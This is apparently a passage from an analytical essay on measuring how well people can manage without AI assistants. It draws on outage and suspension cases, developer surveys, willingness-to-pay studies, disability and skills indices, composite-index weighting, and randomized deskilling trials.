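Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared more than 36,000 programmers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before Italy's ban on ChatGPT and the four after it. They used the programmers' public activity on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Overall, the ban had no significant effect on the Italians' output, although they resolved slightly fewer of the bugs and requests listed on their projects. Less experienced Italian programmers,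 meaning those who opened their accounts in 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban. ChatGPT's faulty code may have been slowing them down, but Kreitmeir and Raschky can't rule out that the tool had been a distraction.

People still quote a much more dramatic result, a fall in output of about 50%, from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an earlier version that the 2024 paper replaces. The fall was in the chance of publishing a finished software release. It lasted two working days and appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. Other measures of these users' output did not change significantly.

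Many Italians seem to have looked for a way round the ban. On the first working day, the share of Google searches about virtual private networks, which can disguise a user's location, was 52 percentage points higher than the 2023 version estimated it would otherwise have been. Programmers could also switch to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that the ban did not affect. The GitHub data don't record who had been using ChatGPT, who got round the ban, who switched and who carried on without AI, so the small overall effect is weak evidence of how well anyone worked without it. An outage can help researchers estimate skill only if they know who lost access. The study is also dated, because programmers in 2023 gave far less of their work to AI than many do today.

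The suspension of two Anthropic models in 2026 was more abrupt. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control order at 5:21 in the afternoon of 12 June. The order barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, so nobody had time to practise working without them.

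But the company's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, so most users could switch models without changing provider. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised businesses to find any software that called the suspended models and to consider disabling or rerouting it. Anthropic issued its statement on the day of the order, so it doesn't cover what customers did next. They most likely switched to another model, but this is a guess based on how easy it was to switch. An order covering every American provider would have been a much harder test, because it would have removed the rivals that people usually count as their exit.

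A third case came to nothing. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several companies, because it did not trust Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, to respect its terms. It proposed a cutoff on 12 November, which The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (2026) describes as the longest notice the contract allowed. Users therefore had 76 days to prepare. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) gave them three options:

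- They could connect their own paid OpenAI account, which would not work with autocomplete and several other features.
- They could install OpenAI's own coding extension inside Cursor.
- They could choose another company's model.

All three kept the programmer working with AI, and writing code by hand was not on the list.

OpenAI did not go through with the cutoff. It extended access on 12 November without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced an agreement to keep its models in the tool, now called Grok Build. The agreement includes what Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) calls stronger protections on how the models may be used. We can't learn from this episode what users do after losing a model, because they never lost it. But their access depended throughout on a quarrel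 between two companies, which is the kind of dependence Pettit objects to.

OpenAI's planned withdrawal of its models from Cursor might not have disrupted much. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of user traffic. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reported this as 5% of customers, but the two shares can differ because a few heavy users can account for a lot of traffic. Neither figure shows which programmers used only OpenAI's models.

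Sometimes users switch models without deciding to. Companies regularly retire old models, and TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) notes that Google planned to redirect requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer model from 1 December 2026. Software that relied on the old model would keep running but get different answers. A study that counts only outages would miss this change, and users might too.

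### Developers who would not work without AI

By avoiding an experiment, programmers have shown something about what people would lose in a full exit. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 19% slower in early 2025, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. It began a second experiment that August with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects. METR paid them $50 an hour and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

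METR (2026) reported in February that recruitment had become a problem because a growing share of developers said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even at that rate and on tasks of their own choosing. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. Some developers did not finish all the tasks that METR assigned to the condition without AI, and one finished none of theirs.

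The missing tasks make the productivity results hard to interpret. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, but the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, because the developers and tasks that AI would speed up most were the most likely to be missing from the study. It also believes these selection effects involved a minority of developers and tasks.

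The refusals don't show that developers can no longer program. The developer with the 20-hour tasks expected to be able to finish them, and objected to the time. That time is a burden of exiting, and the quality of the unaided code could be as high as ever. The participants had a median of ten years' experience, and METR did not test whether their unaided skill had changed. Some of those who refused may have lost skill, but we can't tell from a refusal, because a highly skilled programmer has the same reason to avoid 18 unnecessary hours.

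The finding also doesn't clearly show how much developers would need to be paid to work without AI. METR had paid $150 an hour in the first experiment, and it says the cut to $50 probably contributed to the refusals. A developer who declined might have accepted the old rate, or might have found $50 too little for any work, even with AI. A researcher could separate these explanations by offering different people different rates and offering some of them work with AI allowed throughout.

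### Paying people to give a service up

Economists put a price on exit more directly by asking how much someone would have to be paid to go without a service for a fixed period. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being* (2019), Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers gave large samples of Americans choices of this kind. In 2017 the median person wanted about $17,500 to give up all search engines for a year, $8,400 to give up email and $3,600 to give up digital maps. Most of these choices were hypothetical. For Facebook, the researchers made some of them real by paying randomly selected participants to stay off the site, and the median price was around $40 to $50 a month.

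Collis and Brynjolfsson later applied the method to AI. In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), they reported that American users wanted an average of $98 to go without generative AI for a month.

Which exit a survey measures depends on how the question is worded. Someone who gives up one search engine can use another, so the payment only has to cover the inconvenience of switching, while someone who gives up all of them has to manage with libraries, friends and memory. In the invented figures, Ruth would lose 0.08 by giving up her own assistant and 0.43 by giving up all AI services. A survey should ask both questions, because the difference between the answers shows how much the rival services are worth to the person answering.

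How hard it is to leave also depends on what other people do. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn et al., 2023) found that American students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks if their fellow students stayed. The same students would have paid $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. AI at work may be similar, because a clerk who gives it up alone still has to meet deadlines set for colleagues who use it.

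These prices can't replace a test of ability. Ruth and Amira might both ask for $98, Ruth because she could no longer write a good letter and Amira because she values her evenings. Richer people can also hold out for more, so a high price may reflect a high income. These surveys supply the cost in the exit calculation, but the quality has to be measured another way.

### A fallback nobody has practised

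People may report the quality they remember. Ruth's unaided letters scored 71 two years ago, and if asked today, she might say in good faith that she could always write the letter herself.

Shelby argues that firms make this mistake when they name human oversight as their protection against an AI failure. In his view, people are a real fallback only if the firm employs enough of them, they can still do the work without the AI, and they do it often enough to stay capable. He calls a fallback that exists only on paper "fictional". He classifies a firm's dependence on an AI system by what would happen if it lost the system:

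- A dependence is *substitutable* if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort.
- It is *degradable* if the service could continue in a reduced form, for instance by hand.
- It is *irreducible* if the service would fail along with the AI.

A bank that uses a chatbot to answer customers has a degradable service as long as it keeps a call centre that can take over. If it cuts the call centre's staff because the chatbot does so well, the dependence moves towards irreducible, even though the emergency plan still mentions the call centre. Shelby recommends rehearsing the switch regularly and treating it as a serious finding if a fallback turns out to exist only on paper.

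His paper is a conceptual argument with invented examples, so it doesn't show how often real fallbacks fail. It also concerns services that may have to recover within hours, whereas Ruth has time to restore her skill. "Fictional" is therefore too strong a word for her skill, though it fits Tom's.

To apply the argument, a measurer should judge the quality of a person's exit by testing their fallback capability, not by relying on remembered or self-reported skill. The measurer should also count the practice needed to reach that capability as part of what the exit requires.

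## Choosing the tasks and weighting them

A letter to an electricity company is only one of the many tasks people now give AI assistants. Nobody can test them all, so a measurer has to choose a few. A good place to start is the lists of everyday abilities that doctors, social workers and statisticians have been drawing up since at least the 1960s.

### Three existing lists

The physician Sidney Katz and his colleagues developed the Index of Activities of Daily Living to follow older and chronically ill patients. It covers bathing, dressing, going to the toilet, getting in and out of a bed or chair, continence and eating. In *Progress in Development of the Index of ADL* (1970), Katz, Downs and colleagues justified these six by the order in which some patients recovered them. Eating and continence came back first, then getting in and out of a bed or chair and going to the toilet, and finally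 dressing and bathing. Children acquire the abilities in a similar order, so Katz and colleagues concluded that the six are biologically basic.

Grades run from A, for a patient who needs no help, to G, for one who needs help with everything. They follow the order of recovery, so a patient with grade D needs help with bathing, dressing and one other activity. Usually fewer than 5% of patients don't fit the pattern. Merck Manuals' *Modified Katz Activities of Daily Living (ADL) Scale* instead gives a point for each activity, for a total between 0 and 6.

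Raters using the original index record the help a patient received over two weeks, even if the patient could have managed alone. A measure of exit can't use this rule, because people like Amira can do tasks they normally leave to an assistant. But Katz and colleagues also count patients who move about with a cane or walker as independent. A tester of unaided ability should likewise decide in advance which aids people may keep.

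Lawton and Brody, in *Assessment of Older People* (1969), added more complex activities: using the telephone, shopping, cooking, housekeeping, laundry, travelling, taking medicines and handling money. They thought adults' lives varied too much for one list to fit everybody, but that old age narrows the differences. Each activity scores 1 or 0, and the pass mark is stricter for some than for others. People who need someone to set out their pills in separate doses score 0 for medicines, but people who need help with banking still score 1 for money if they can manage day-to-day purchases.

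Lawton and Brody wanted a scale on which anyone who can do a harder activity can usually do the easier ones too. Cooking, housekeeping and laundry did not fit this pattern for men, probably because many of the men had never been expected to do them. Lawton and Brody therefore scored men on five activities and women on eight, and Merck Manuals' *Lawton Instrumental Activities of Daily Living Scale* still does. A list of AI tasks could have the same problem if it measured what people usually do. If one partner in a couple handles all the contracts, the other would be scored as incapable without ever having tried.

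The third list comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. Its Survey of Adult Skills tests people aged 16 to 65 in literacy, numeracy and, since the 2023 round, adaptive problem solving, which means reaching a goal while the situation changes. The OECD chose broad, learnable skills that people need in many jobs and in daily life. It scores each skill from 0 to 500, and the results belong with the evidence from supervised examinations. The survey has the advantage of giving people problems to solve, but Ruth couldn't learn from a literacy score whether she could contest her bill.

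### Asking people or watching them

Asking people what they can do is much cheaper than testing them. Lawton and Brody had social workers rate each person using the best available source, which could be the person, a relative or an employee of an institution. They warned that all of these people may be biased. When two social workers rated the same 12 interviews, their scores correlated at 0.85. But both had heard the same answers, so their agreement doesn't show that the answers were true.

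Katz and colleagues describe a daughter who says she supervises her mother whenever the mother moves about. An observer finds that the mother moves entirely on her own and that the daughter only means she is always within earshot. To check such reports, an observer could ask a patient to show her the bathroom and fetch a medicine from another room, and watch how they got up and walked.

Research on other abilities suggests that self-reports would be a weak measure of what people can do without AI. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of only 0.29 between people's assessments of their abilities and their measured performance. The correlation was higher for specific, familiar tasks. People who have used an AI assistant for years may have had little recent feedback on their unaided work, so their estimates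 could be worse. Surveys can still establish which tasks people face and who does them.

### Five rules for choosing tasks

The first two rules, on how often a task comes up and what it costs to fail at it, work best together. Suppose, using invented figures, someone who can't check bills gets twelve a year and overlooks a £20 error in one out of twenty. The expected loss is £12 a year. If the same person signs a contract every four years and has a one-in-ten chance of missing a clause that costs £3,000, the expected loss is £75 a year. A list based on frequency alone would include the bills and leave out the contracts.

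The third rule is how far AI now does the task, and the data on this are thin. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) classified a large sample of conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. About 8% involved personal writing or communication, and about 6% concerned health, fitness, beauty or self-care. In 2026 figures collected by Fan, coursework accounts for roughly one in eight conversations on a major assistant. In the most common type of interaction there (32.6%), the user hands over a task and receives the output. In a separate set of 574,740 student conversations, students handed over creating and analysing far more often than simpler mental work.

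These are shares of conversations, but we need to know what share of each task AI does. If 8% of conversations involve personal writing, AI could be writing a tenth of people's complaint letters or nearly all of them. A short survey could measure AI's share by asking people whether they, another person or an AI wrote their last complaint letter.

A task is worth including even if people rarely use AI for it today, because the best time to get a baseline score is before they start giving it to AI.

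The fourth rule is to consider how quickly people would need help. This affects both whether to include a task and how to test it, because people should get only as much preparation time as they would have in real life. The fifth is to consider whether anyone still needs the skill, judged by whether people would have to do the task if AI became unavailable. If hardly anyone now does the task by hand, that may be the dependence the test is meant to find.

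The table applies the rules to six candidate tasks. The entries are rough judgements for an ordinary adult in a rich country, and local data should replace them.

| Task | How often | Cost of failure | How far AI does it | Time available | Still needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a contract | A few times a year | High, and can last for years | Partly, through summaries | Days | Yes, the contract binds whoever signs it |
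| Checking a bill | Monthly | Usually low | A little | Weeks | Yes, while companies make mistakes |
| Finding a route | Weekly or more | Low in a town, high on a mountain | Almost entirely, through navigation apps | Minutes | Yes, though signs do part of the work |
| Writing a complaint | Yearly | Moderate | Widely | Weeks | Yes, unless a simple form replaces the letter |
| Judging a health claim | Monthly | Occasionally severe | Increasingly | Hours to weeks | Yes |
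| Planning a budget | Monthly | High for people without savings | A little | Weeks | Yes |

All six tasks are worth testing, but not in the same way. The route test should come without warning, while people writing a complaint could have a few days to practise. Budgeting would mainly provide an early score. If money allowed only three tasks, contracts and health claims would come first because of the harm failure can cause, and complaints would come next because AI already writes so many of them.

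Each task also needs a precise description. "Reading a contract" could mean reading anything from a gym membership agreement to a mortgage. A usable version would be to read a four-page tenancy agreement and say how much notice the tenant must give, who pays for repairs and what it would cost to leave early.

### Setting the adequacy threshold

Ruth's threshold of 60 rested on the claim that letters scoring 60 usually get bills corrected. To check this, a measurer would collect real letters with known outcomes, have markers score them without seeing the outcomes, and compare success rates. Suppose the company corrected the bill after 45% of letters scoring 50–59, 80% of those scoring 60–69 and 84% of those scoring 70 or more (again invented). A threshold of 60 would make sense because the success rate rises sharply there and only slightly at higher scores. The letters should all concern bills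 that really were wrong, or the rates will partly reflect the strength of the complaints.

Some tasks have no such record. Examiners often set thresholds with the Angoff method, in which judges imagine a barely competent person and estimate that person's chance of answering each question correctly. If they put the chance at 0.8 for seven questions about a tenancy agreement and 0.4 for the other three, the threshold is 7 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.4 = 6.8 out of 10. Lawyers might imagine someone too able, so the panel should include tenants and housing advisers.

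Either way, the measurer has to decide how reliably someone must complete a task to count as able to do it. In the Survey of Adult Skills, a person with a score of 250 has about a 67% chance of completing a task rated 250. That may be adequate for a complaint, which Ruth can send again, but it is too low for working out a dose of medicine. If the threshold is too low, the measurer will tell people they can manage tasks they can't, and if it is too high, the measurer will send them to practise tasks they can already do. The more harm a failure would cause, the more important it is to avoid setting the threshold too low.

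A fixed percentile of people's scores and the assistant's own score both make poor thresholds. If the bottom quarter of people fail by definition, a quarter will still fail after everyone has improved. A threshold set at the assistant's score rises with each new model.

### Retiring obsolete skills

In Lawton and Brody's scale, the highest level of telephone use involves looking up and dialling numbers, which few people with a mobile phone now do. Merck Manuals still gives writing cheques as an example of managing money, though someone who has never owned a chequebook may run a household's finances well.

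A measurer should therefore publish a rule for removing tasks before collecting any results. This makes it harder for an organisation to improve its results by dropping the tasks that people fail. One possible rule is to review the list every five years and drop a task if, in two successive reviews, fewer than 2% of adults had to get it done in the previous year by any means, and failing at it would seldom cause serious harm. The five years and the 2% are only suggestions. Under this rule, writing a complaint letter stays on the list even if AI writes every such letter in the country, because people still need the letters. The task is dropped if companies replace letters with a one-page form, and filling in the form may take its place.

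Removing a task can raise a person's pass rate even if their ability hasn't improved. Someone who passes three of six tasks has a pass rate of 50%, but dropping a failed task raises it to 60%. The measurer should therefore calculate results for both the old and new lists in the year of the change. When the OECD switched from testing problem solving with computers to testing adaptive problem solving, it could not compare the new scores with the old ones.

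### Weights

Suppose person A scores 0.9 on checking a bill, finding a route, writing a complaint and planning a budget, but only 0.2 on reading a contract and judging a health claim. Person B scores 0.6 on all six. Whether A or B looks better at managing without AI depends on how much each task counts.

The standard guide to such choices is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), produced with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It treats all weights as value judgements, including equal ones. Equal weights are simple, but they make the result depend on how finely the tasks are divided. Splitting "writing a complaint" into complaints about bills, parcels and trains would triple its influence. The handbook also warns that using two highly correlated indicators can lead to double counting, but it doesn't recommend dropping one for that reason alone, because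 they may measure different things.

Weighting tasks by the harm that failure would cause suits a measure of exit better than weighting them by time, because someone may spend only twenty minutes a year reading contracts and still lose thousands of pounds through a mistake. The expected losses described earlier can supply the weights. Harm varies from person to person, however. A mistake about a health claim, for example, is more dangerous for someone with diabetes. Comparing people therefore requires common weights, but someone deciding what to practise should use their own.

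A public survey can make the weights more legitimate. In what the handbook calls budget allocation, each participant divides 100 points among the indicators, and each indicator's average becomes its weight. This works for at most ten or twelve indicators. The participants are usually experts, but according to the handbook, ordinary voters should decide between broad political goals. Participants may give points to whatever they think has been neglected, so a scare about fake health advice could raise the weight of the health-advice task without making it more important.

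The invented weights below show how much this can matter. B's average is always 0.60. A's is 0.9 − 0.7*w*, where *w* is the combined weight of the two tasks that A does badly.

| Weighting | *w* | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Time spent | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Harm from failure | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Public survey | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

A leads only if *w* is below 3/7, or about 0.43. Changing the weights can change real rankings too. In the handbook's example, an index of technological achievement in 23 countries, South Korea ranks fifth with equal weights. It ranks second when the weights come from judges who compared the indicators in pairs, because they gave 46% of the total weight to technology exports and university education.

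In an average, the weights also determine how much of a gain on one task makes up for a loss on another. If contracts have three times the weight of routes, gaining 0.1 on contracts makes up for losing 0.3 on routes. Someone who calls contracts "three times as important" may not have agreed to that trade. The handbook describes a method that avoids this problem, conjoint analysis, in which people choose between complete profiles, such as A's and B's, and a statistician works out the weights from their choices.

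### Combining the scores

With equal weights, three common ways of combining the scores disagree about A and B.

| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.2) / 6 = 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean | (0.9⁴ × 0.2²)^(1/6) = 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Tasks passed at a threshold of 0.5 | 4 | 6 |

The arithmetic mean lets strong scores make up for weak ones at a constant rate. Raising A's complaint score from 0.9 to 1.0 adds 0.017 to the mean, and so does raising A's contract score from 0.2 to 0.3. This doesn't make sense, because being excellent at complaints can't protect A from a bad contract.

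The geometric mean multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so low scores pull it down much more. The better complaint score would now add only 0.010, while the better contract score would add 0.038. Even perfect scores on the four strong tasks would leave A at 0.58, still behind B. But strengths still partly offset weaknesses, and a single score of zero reduces the whole index to zero.

Counting avoids the trade altogether. Alkire and Foster (2009), in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, measure poverty with two cutoffs. The first is a threshold for each dimension, such as income or schooling, and a person below it is deprived in that dimension. The second, *k*, is the minimum number of deprivations that makes someone poor. Across the six tasks, A has two shortfalls and B has none, so A counts as lacking an adequate fallback if *k* is 1 or 2 but not if it is 3.

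Their main measure multiplies the proportion of people who are poor by the average share of dimensions in which those people are deprived. In a group of two people, A and B, with *k* = 1, only A has a shortfall, failing two tasks out of six, so the result is 1/2 × 2/6 = 1/6. If A began to fail a third task, the result would rise to 1/4, while the proportion of people with a shortfall would stay at 1/2. Alkire and Foster interpret the result as a measure of "unfreedom", by analogy with earlier work that measures freedom by counting the options open to a person. The analogy requires the dimensions to be equally valuable. Where they aren't, the method allows weights, so a measurer could make failure on one dangerous task enough to reach the second cutoff.

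Counting the tasks people can do adequately also requires fewer assumptions than averaging their scores, which treats 0.9 for finding a route as equivalent to 0.9 for reading a contract. For a count, each test only has to separate adequate performance from inadequate.

This count ignores the size of each shortfall. Scores of 0.49 and 0.05 both count as one shortfall, although the first person may need an afternoon's practice and the second a course. Alkire and Foster offer another version that includes the size of each gap. In that version, A's contract score falls short by (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.5, or 60% of the threshold. The result can also change sharply with the threshold. At 0.65, A still passes four tasks while B passes none, so B's lead depends on 0.5 being a defensible standard. Alkire and Foster recommend trying nearby values of both cutoffs. In their example with 45,884 American adults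 and four dimensions, the ranking of the three main ethnic groups was the same for every value of *k*.

For an exit option, counting is the best of the three rules, provided that each task has its own well-founded threshold. A person who stops using AI faces the tasks one at a time, and A's skill with maps doesn't help with a tenancy agreement. If the question is whether A could give up AI altogether, *k* should be 1 for tasks where failure does serious harm, because failing one of them may be enough to keep A from leaving. A higher *k* is useful for finding the people who need the most help. The arithmetic mean is better suited to purposes such as tracking a class's general progress, where a gain on one task can substitute for a gain on another.

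Unlike Katz's grades, a count of four doesn't show which tasks a person failed, so the measurer should list the failed tasks next to the count, with any backups the person has for each.

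## Testing people after the AI is taken away

Ruth's score of 52 came from a withdrawal test with one person and one letter. It roughly estimates what she can do alone today, but it doesn't show how two years with the assistant affected her ability. Her score might have fallen from 71 anyway if she had fewer bills to dispute, or the earlier bill might have been easier. As with Tom, only a comparison with similar people who did not use an assistant can separate the assistant's effect from other causes.

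### The procedure

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, sets out a protocol for testing what people learn from AI tools that help them check claims online. An experiment on complaint letters could follow nearly the same steps:

1. Test everyone without AI at the start. Without this baseline, a group that scores badly at the end may simply have started with weaker writers.
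2. Assign people at random to practise with AI or without it. If they choose for themselves, people who dislike writing may pick the AI, and their low scores will later look like its effect.
3. Give both groups the same amount of time and the same kind of practice. Otherwise one group may do better just because it practised for longer. The period should also resemble the use that the researcher wants to know about.
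4. Take the AI away from everyone, along with anything that does the same job, so that the scores don't include the tool's own work. Say which other aids people may keep.
5. Test both groups straight away. This catches any difference before people have had time to forget what they learned or to practise on their own.
6. Test them again later, after perhaps 7 to 14 days. If the difference has gone by then, it may have come from tiredness, annoyance or a passing habit.
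7. Use new problems every time, and vary which set people get first. This rules out remembered answers and stops an easy set from looking like an improvement.

The result also depends on what the comparison group does. In a hypothetical example from Trattner, people score 70% on the delayed test after practising with AI, 70% after practising alone and 60% after doing something unrelated. The AI users have learned as much as those who practised alone. If they had scored 65%, they would have been behind one group and ahead of the other, and a headline could truthfully have reported either harm or benefit. The relevant comparison is with practising alone for someone who would otherwise write her own letters, and with no practice for someone who would otherwise never write one.

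Researchers can also switch the assistant on and off at random during the immediate test. The difference between scores with and without it measures how much the tool helps now, like the 36 points between Ruth's two scores. Trattner calls this difference "tool-removal cost" but warns that it measures neither lost skill nor dependence.

Dropouts can bias an experiment even when people are randomly assigned to groups. If the people who struggle most without AI leave, those who remain will make the group look more capable than it is. METR had this problem when developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Researchers should report how many people each group started with and how many took each test, and work out how the result would change if the missing people had done badly.

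### Three trials with 1,222 people

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials with American adults recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems that grew from one step, such as 5/6 − 1/3, to three. For the first 12 problems, 191 randomly chosen participants had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared, and everyone did the last three alone. Participants saw the correct solution whenever they gave a wrong answer and could skip any problem.

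The AI group solved 57% of the final problems and the control group 74%, but the two groups were no longer comparable by then. Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. People who couldn't do fractions could get three right by copying from the AI, but not by working alone. The exclusions removed 6 of the 191 people with AI and 43 of the 163 without it, so the control group lost many of its weakest members.

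If the AI group had originally contained the same share of such people, about 44 of them would have stayed in. If all 44 had scored zero, the other 141 would have averaged 0.75, and the gap would have vanished. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that we can't tell from the first trial how large the effect is.

Liu and colleagues fixed the problem in the second trial, which had 667 people. Everyone first did three easy problems alone, and the researchers based exclusions on those problems and an attention check. They dropped about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. They also gave the control group a sidebar with worked solutions to the three easy problems and removed it before the test, so both groups saw their screens change. The AI group solved 71% of the test problems and the control group solved 77%. Among people who had solved all three easy problems, the AI group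 solved 78% and the control group 85%.

A gap of 0.06 is therefore a better estimate than 0.17, but part of it may come from remembering one problem. In both fraction trials, the first test problem, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had already appeared during practice. The control group had worked on it themselves, while some of the AI group had probably copied the answer.

The third trial tested reading instead of arithmetic. Its 201 participants read pairs of short texts and chose how one text's author would respond to the other. After one unaided question, they answered five practice questions with or without GPT-5, then three more unaided. The AI group got 76% of the final questions right and the control group 89%, so the effect extends beyond fractions.

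### How much of the fall comes from giving up

Liu and colleagues counted a skipped problem as wrong, so a low solve rate can mean that people couldn't do the problems or that they didn't try. In the first trial, the AI group skipped 0.20 of the test problems and the control group 0.11. Dividing the solve rate by the share of problems attempted gives each group's accuracy when it did try:

- AI group: 0.57 / 0.80 = 0.71
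- Control group: 0.74 / 0.89 = 0.83

If the AI group had skipped only as often as the control group and kept its accuracy of 0.71, it would have solved 0.89 × 0.71 = 0.63 of the problems. Skipping therefore accounts for roughly 0.06 of the 0.17 gap, and lower accuracy for the other 0.11.

This calculation assumes that people would have done as well on the problems they skipped as on the ones they tried. But they may well have skipped the problems they found hardest, and people who skip a lot may be weaker at fractions. Skipping explains none of the gap if every skipped problem would have been wrong, and about half of it if every one would have been right, in which case the two groups would have solved 0.77 and 0.85 of the problems. The unequal exclusions could also have distorted the skip rates, so the split is more useful as an illustration of the method than as an estimate of AI's effect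 on persistence.

The other trials give mixed evidence that AI makes people give up sooner. In the second trial, the skip rates were 0.10 and 0.07, a difference that could easily be chance. In the reading trial, they were 0.08 and 0.01, which is unlikely to be chance, but Liu and colleagues also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip. They suggest that instant answers from AI change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder. None of the trials tested this explanation.

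Ruth would need to know whether she lacked ability or persistence, because practice helps someone who can't write the letter, while someone who gives up may only need a stronger reason to finish. A tester could let people skip problems freely, then offer them money to go back to the ones they skipped. Any they now solve were skipped for lack of persistence, and any they still get wrong after a serious attempt show a lack of ability.

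### Asking for answers and asking for hints

After the second trial, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant, and most said mainly to get answers.

| Second trial | People | Test problems solved | Test problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI mainly for answers | 189 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Used AI for hints or clarification | 82 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Had AI but did not use it | 37 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
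| Control group | 277 | 0.77 | 0.07 |

People who asked for hints did about as well as the control group, which suggests that the harm comes from asking for answers. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed from the start. The 37 people in the third row practised without AI, as the control group did, yet the share of problems they solved was 0.12 higher, probably because they were better at fractions or more determined to begin with. The people who asked for answers may have been worse at fractions or less determined, even though all the groups had similar scores on the three easy problems at the start.

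A similar pattern appears in programming. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 mostly junior software engineers 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. As in the fraction trials, one group had an AI assistant and the other didn't. The assistant sat in a sidebar and could write the correct code. Everyone then took a quiz they knew was coming, without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the control group 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

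The engineers didn't know Trio before the study, so it is about failing to form a skill rather than losing one. That makes it more relevant to Tom than to Ruth.

In its own account of the experiment, Anthropic sorted the AI users into six patterns using screen recordings. Twelve people relied on the assistant to write or debug their code, and the average scores for their three patterns ranged from 24% to 39%. Another twelve asked for explanations or asked only about concepts, and their averages ranged from 65% to 86%, similar to or better than the control group's. The groups are tiny, and the 86% comes from two people. They had the AI write their code, like the people who delegated everything, but then asked it questions until they understood the result.

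### Changing how people use the tool

Researchers avoid self-selection by randomly assigning the kind of help people receive. Bastani and colleagues (2025) did this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised maths with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, others used a version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld solutions, and a control group had no AI. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hint-giving version by 127%. Everyone then took an exam unaided. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group, while those who had used the hint-giving version scored about the same as the control group.

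Withholding the solutions therefore prevented the harm, but it didn't make students better at maths than practising without AI did. Practice scores were a very poor guide to what students could do alone, since the group that more than doubled its scores gained nothing on the exam.

In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), Maier, Schwabe and colleagues tested a milder restriction with 704 British adults. Their assistant gave guidance on fraction problems by default and a complete answer only when explicitly asked. They told participants beforehand that the final test would measure what they could do without it. People who had practised with the assistant solved 62% of the test problems and people who had practised without AI solved 65%, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of those who practised with the assistant ever asked for a complete answer, whereas 61% of the AI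 group in Liu and colleagues' second trial said they had used the assistant mainly for answers.

The milder assistant may still have been harmful. Maier and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.30 standard deviations, so they could easily have missed an effect of 0.20, the size Liu and colleagues found in their second trial.

Some participants received feedback after each problem on how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. They asked for fewer complete answers than people without the feedback, and their odds of solving a test problem were about 1.5 times as high. Both effects only just reached statistical significance. But because the feedback was assigned at random, this is better evidence than the comparison of answer-seekers with hint-seekers. Another group earned fewer practice points when they asked for more help. They used the assistant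 less but didn't do better on the test.

Researchers can also change how much help people seek by deducting points for each request. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, asked 124 American graduates to put six objects in order from a list of logical clues. They solved puzzles alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without the option of help, then alone again. Each request for help revealed the correct place of one object. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request lost one group 0.1 points and another 0.18. A third group had no help.

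In the final phase, all three groups placed about the same number of objects correctly. But people whose help had been cheap took an average of 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 for those who had paid more and 92 for those who had received no help. A test that recorded only accuracy would have missed this difference, even though the extra time would make it harder to stop using the AI.
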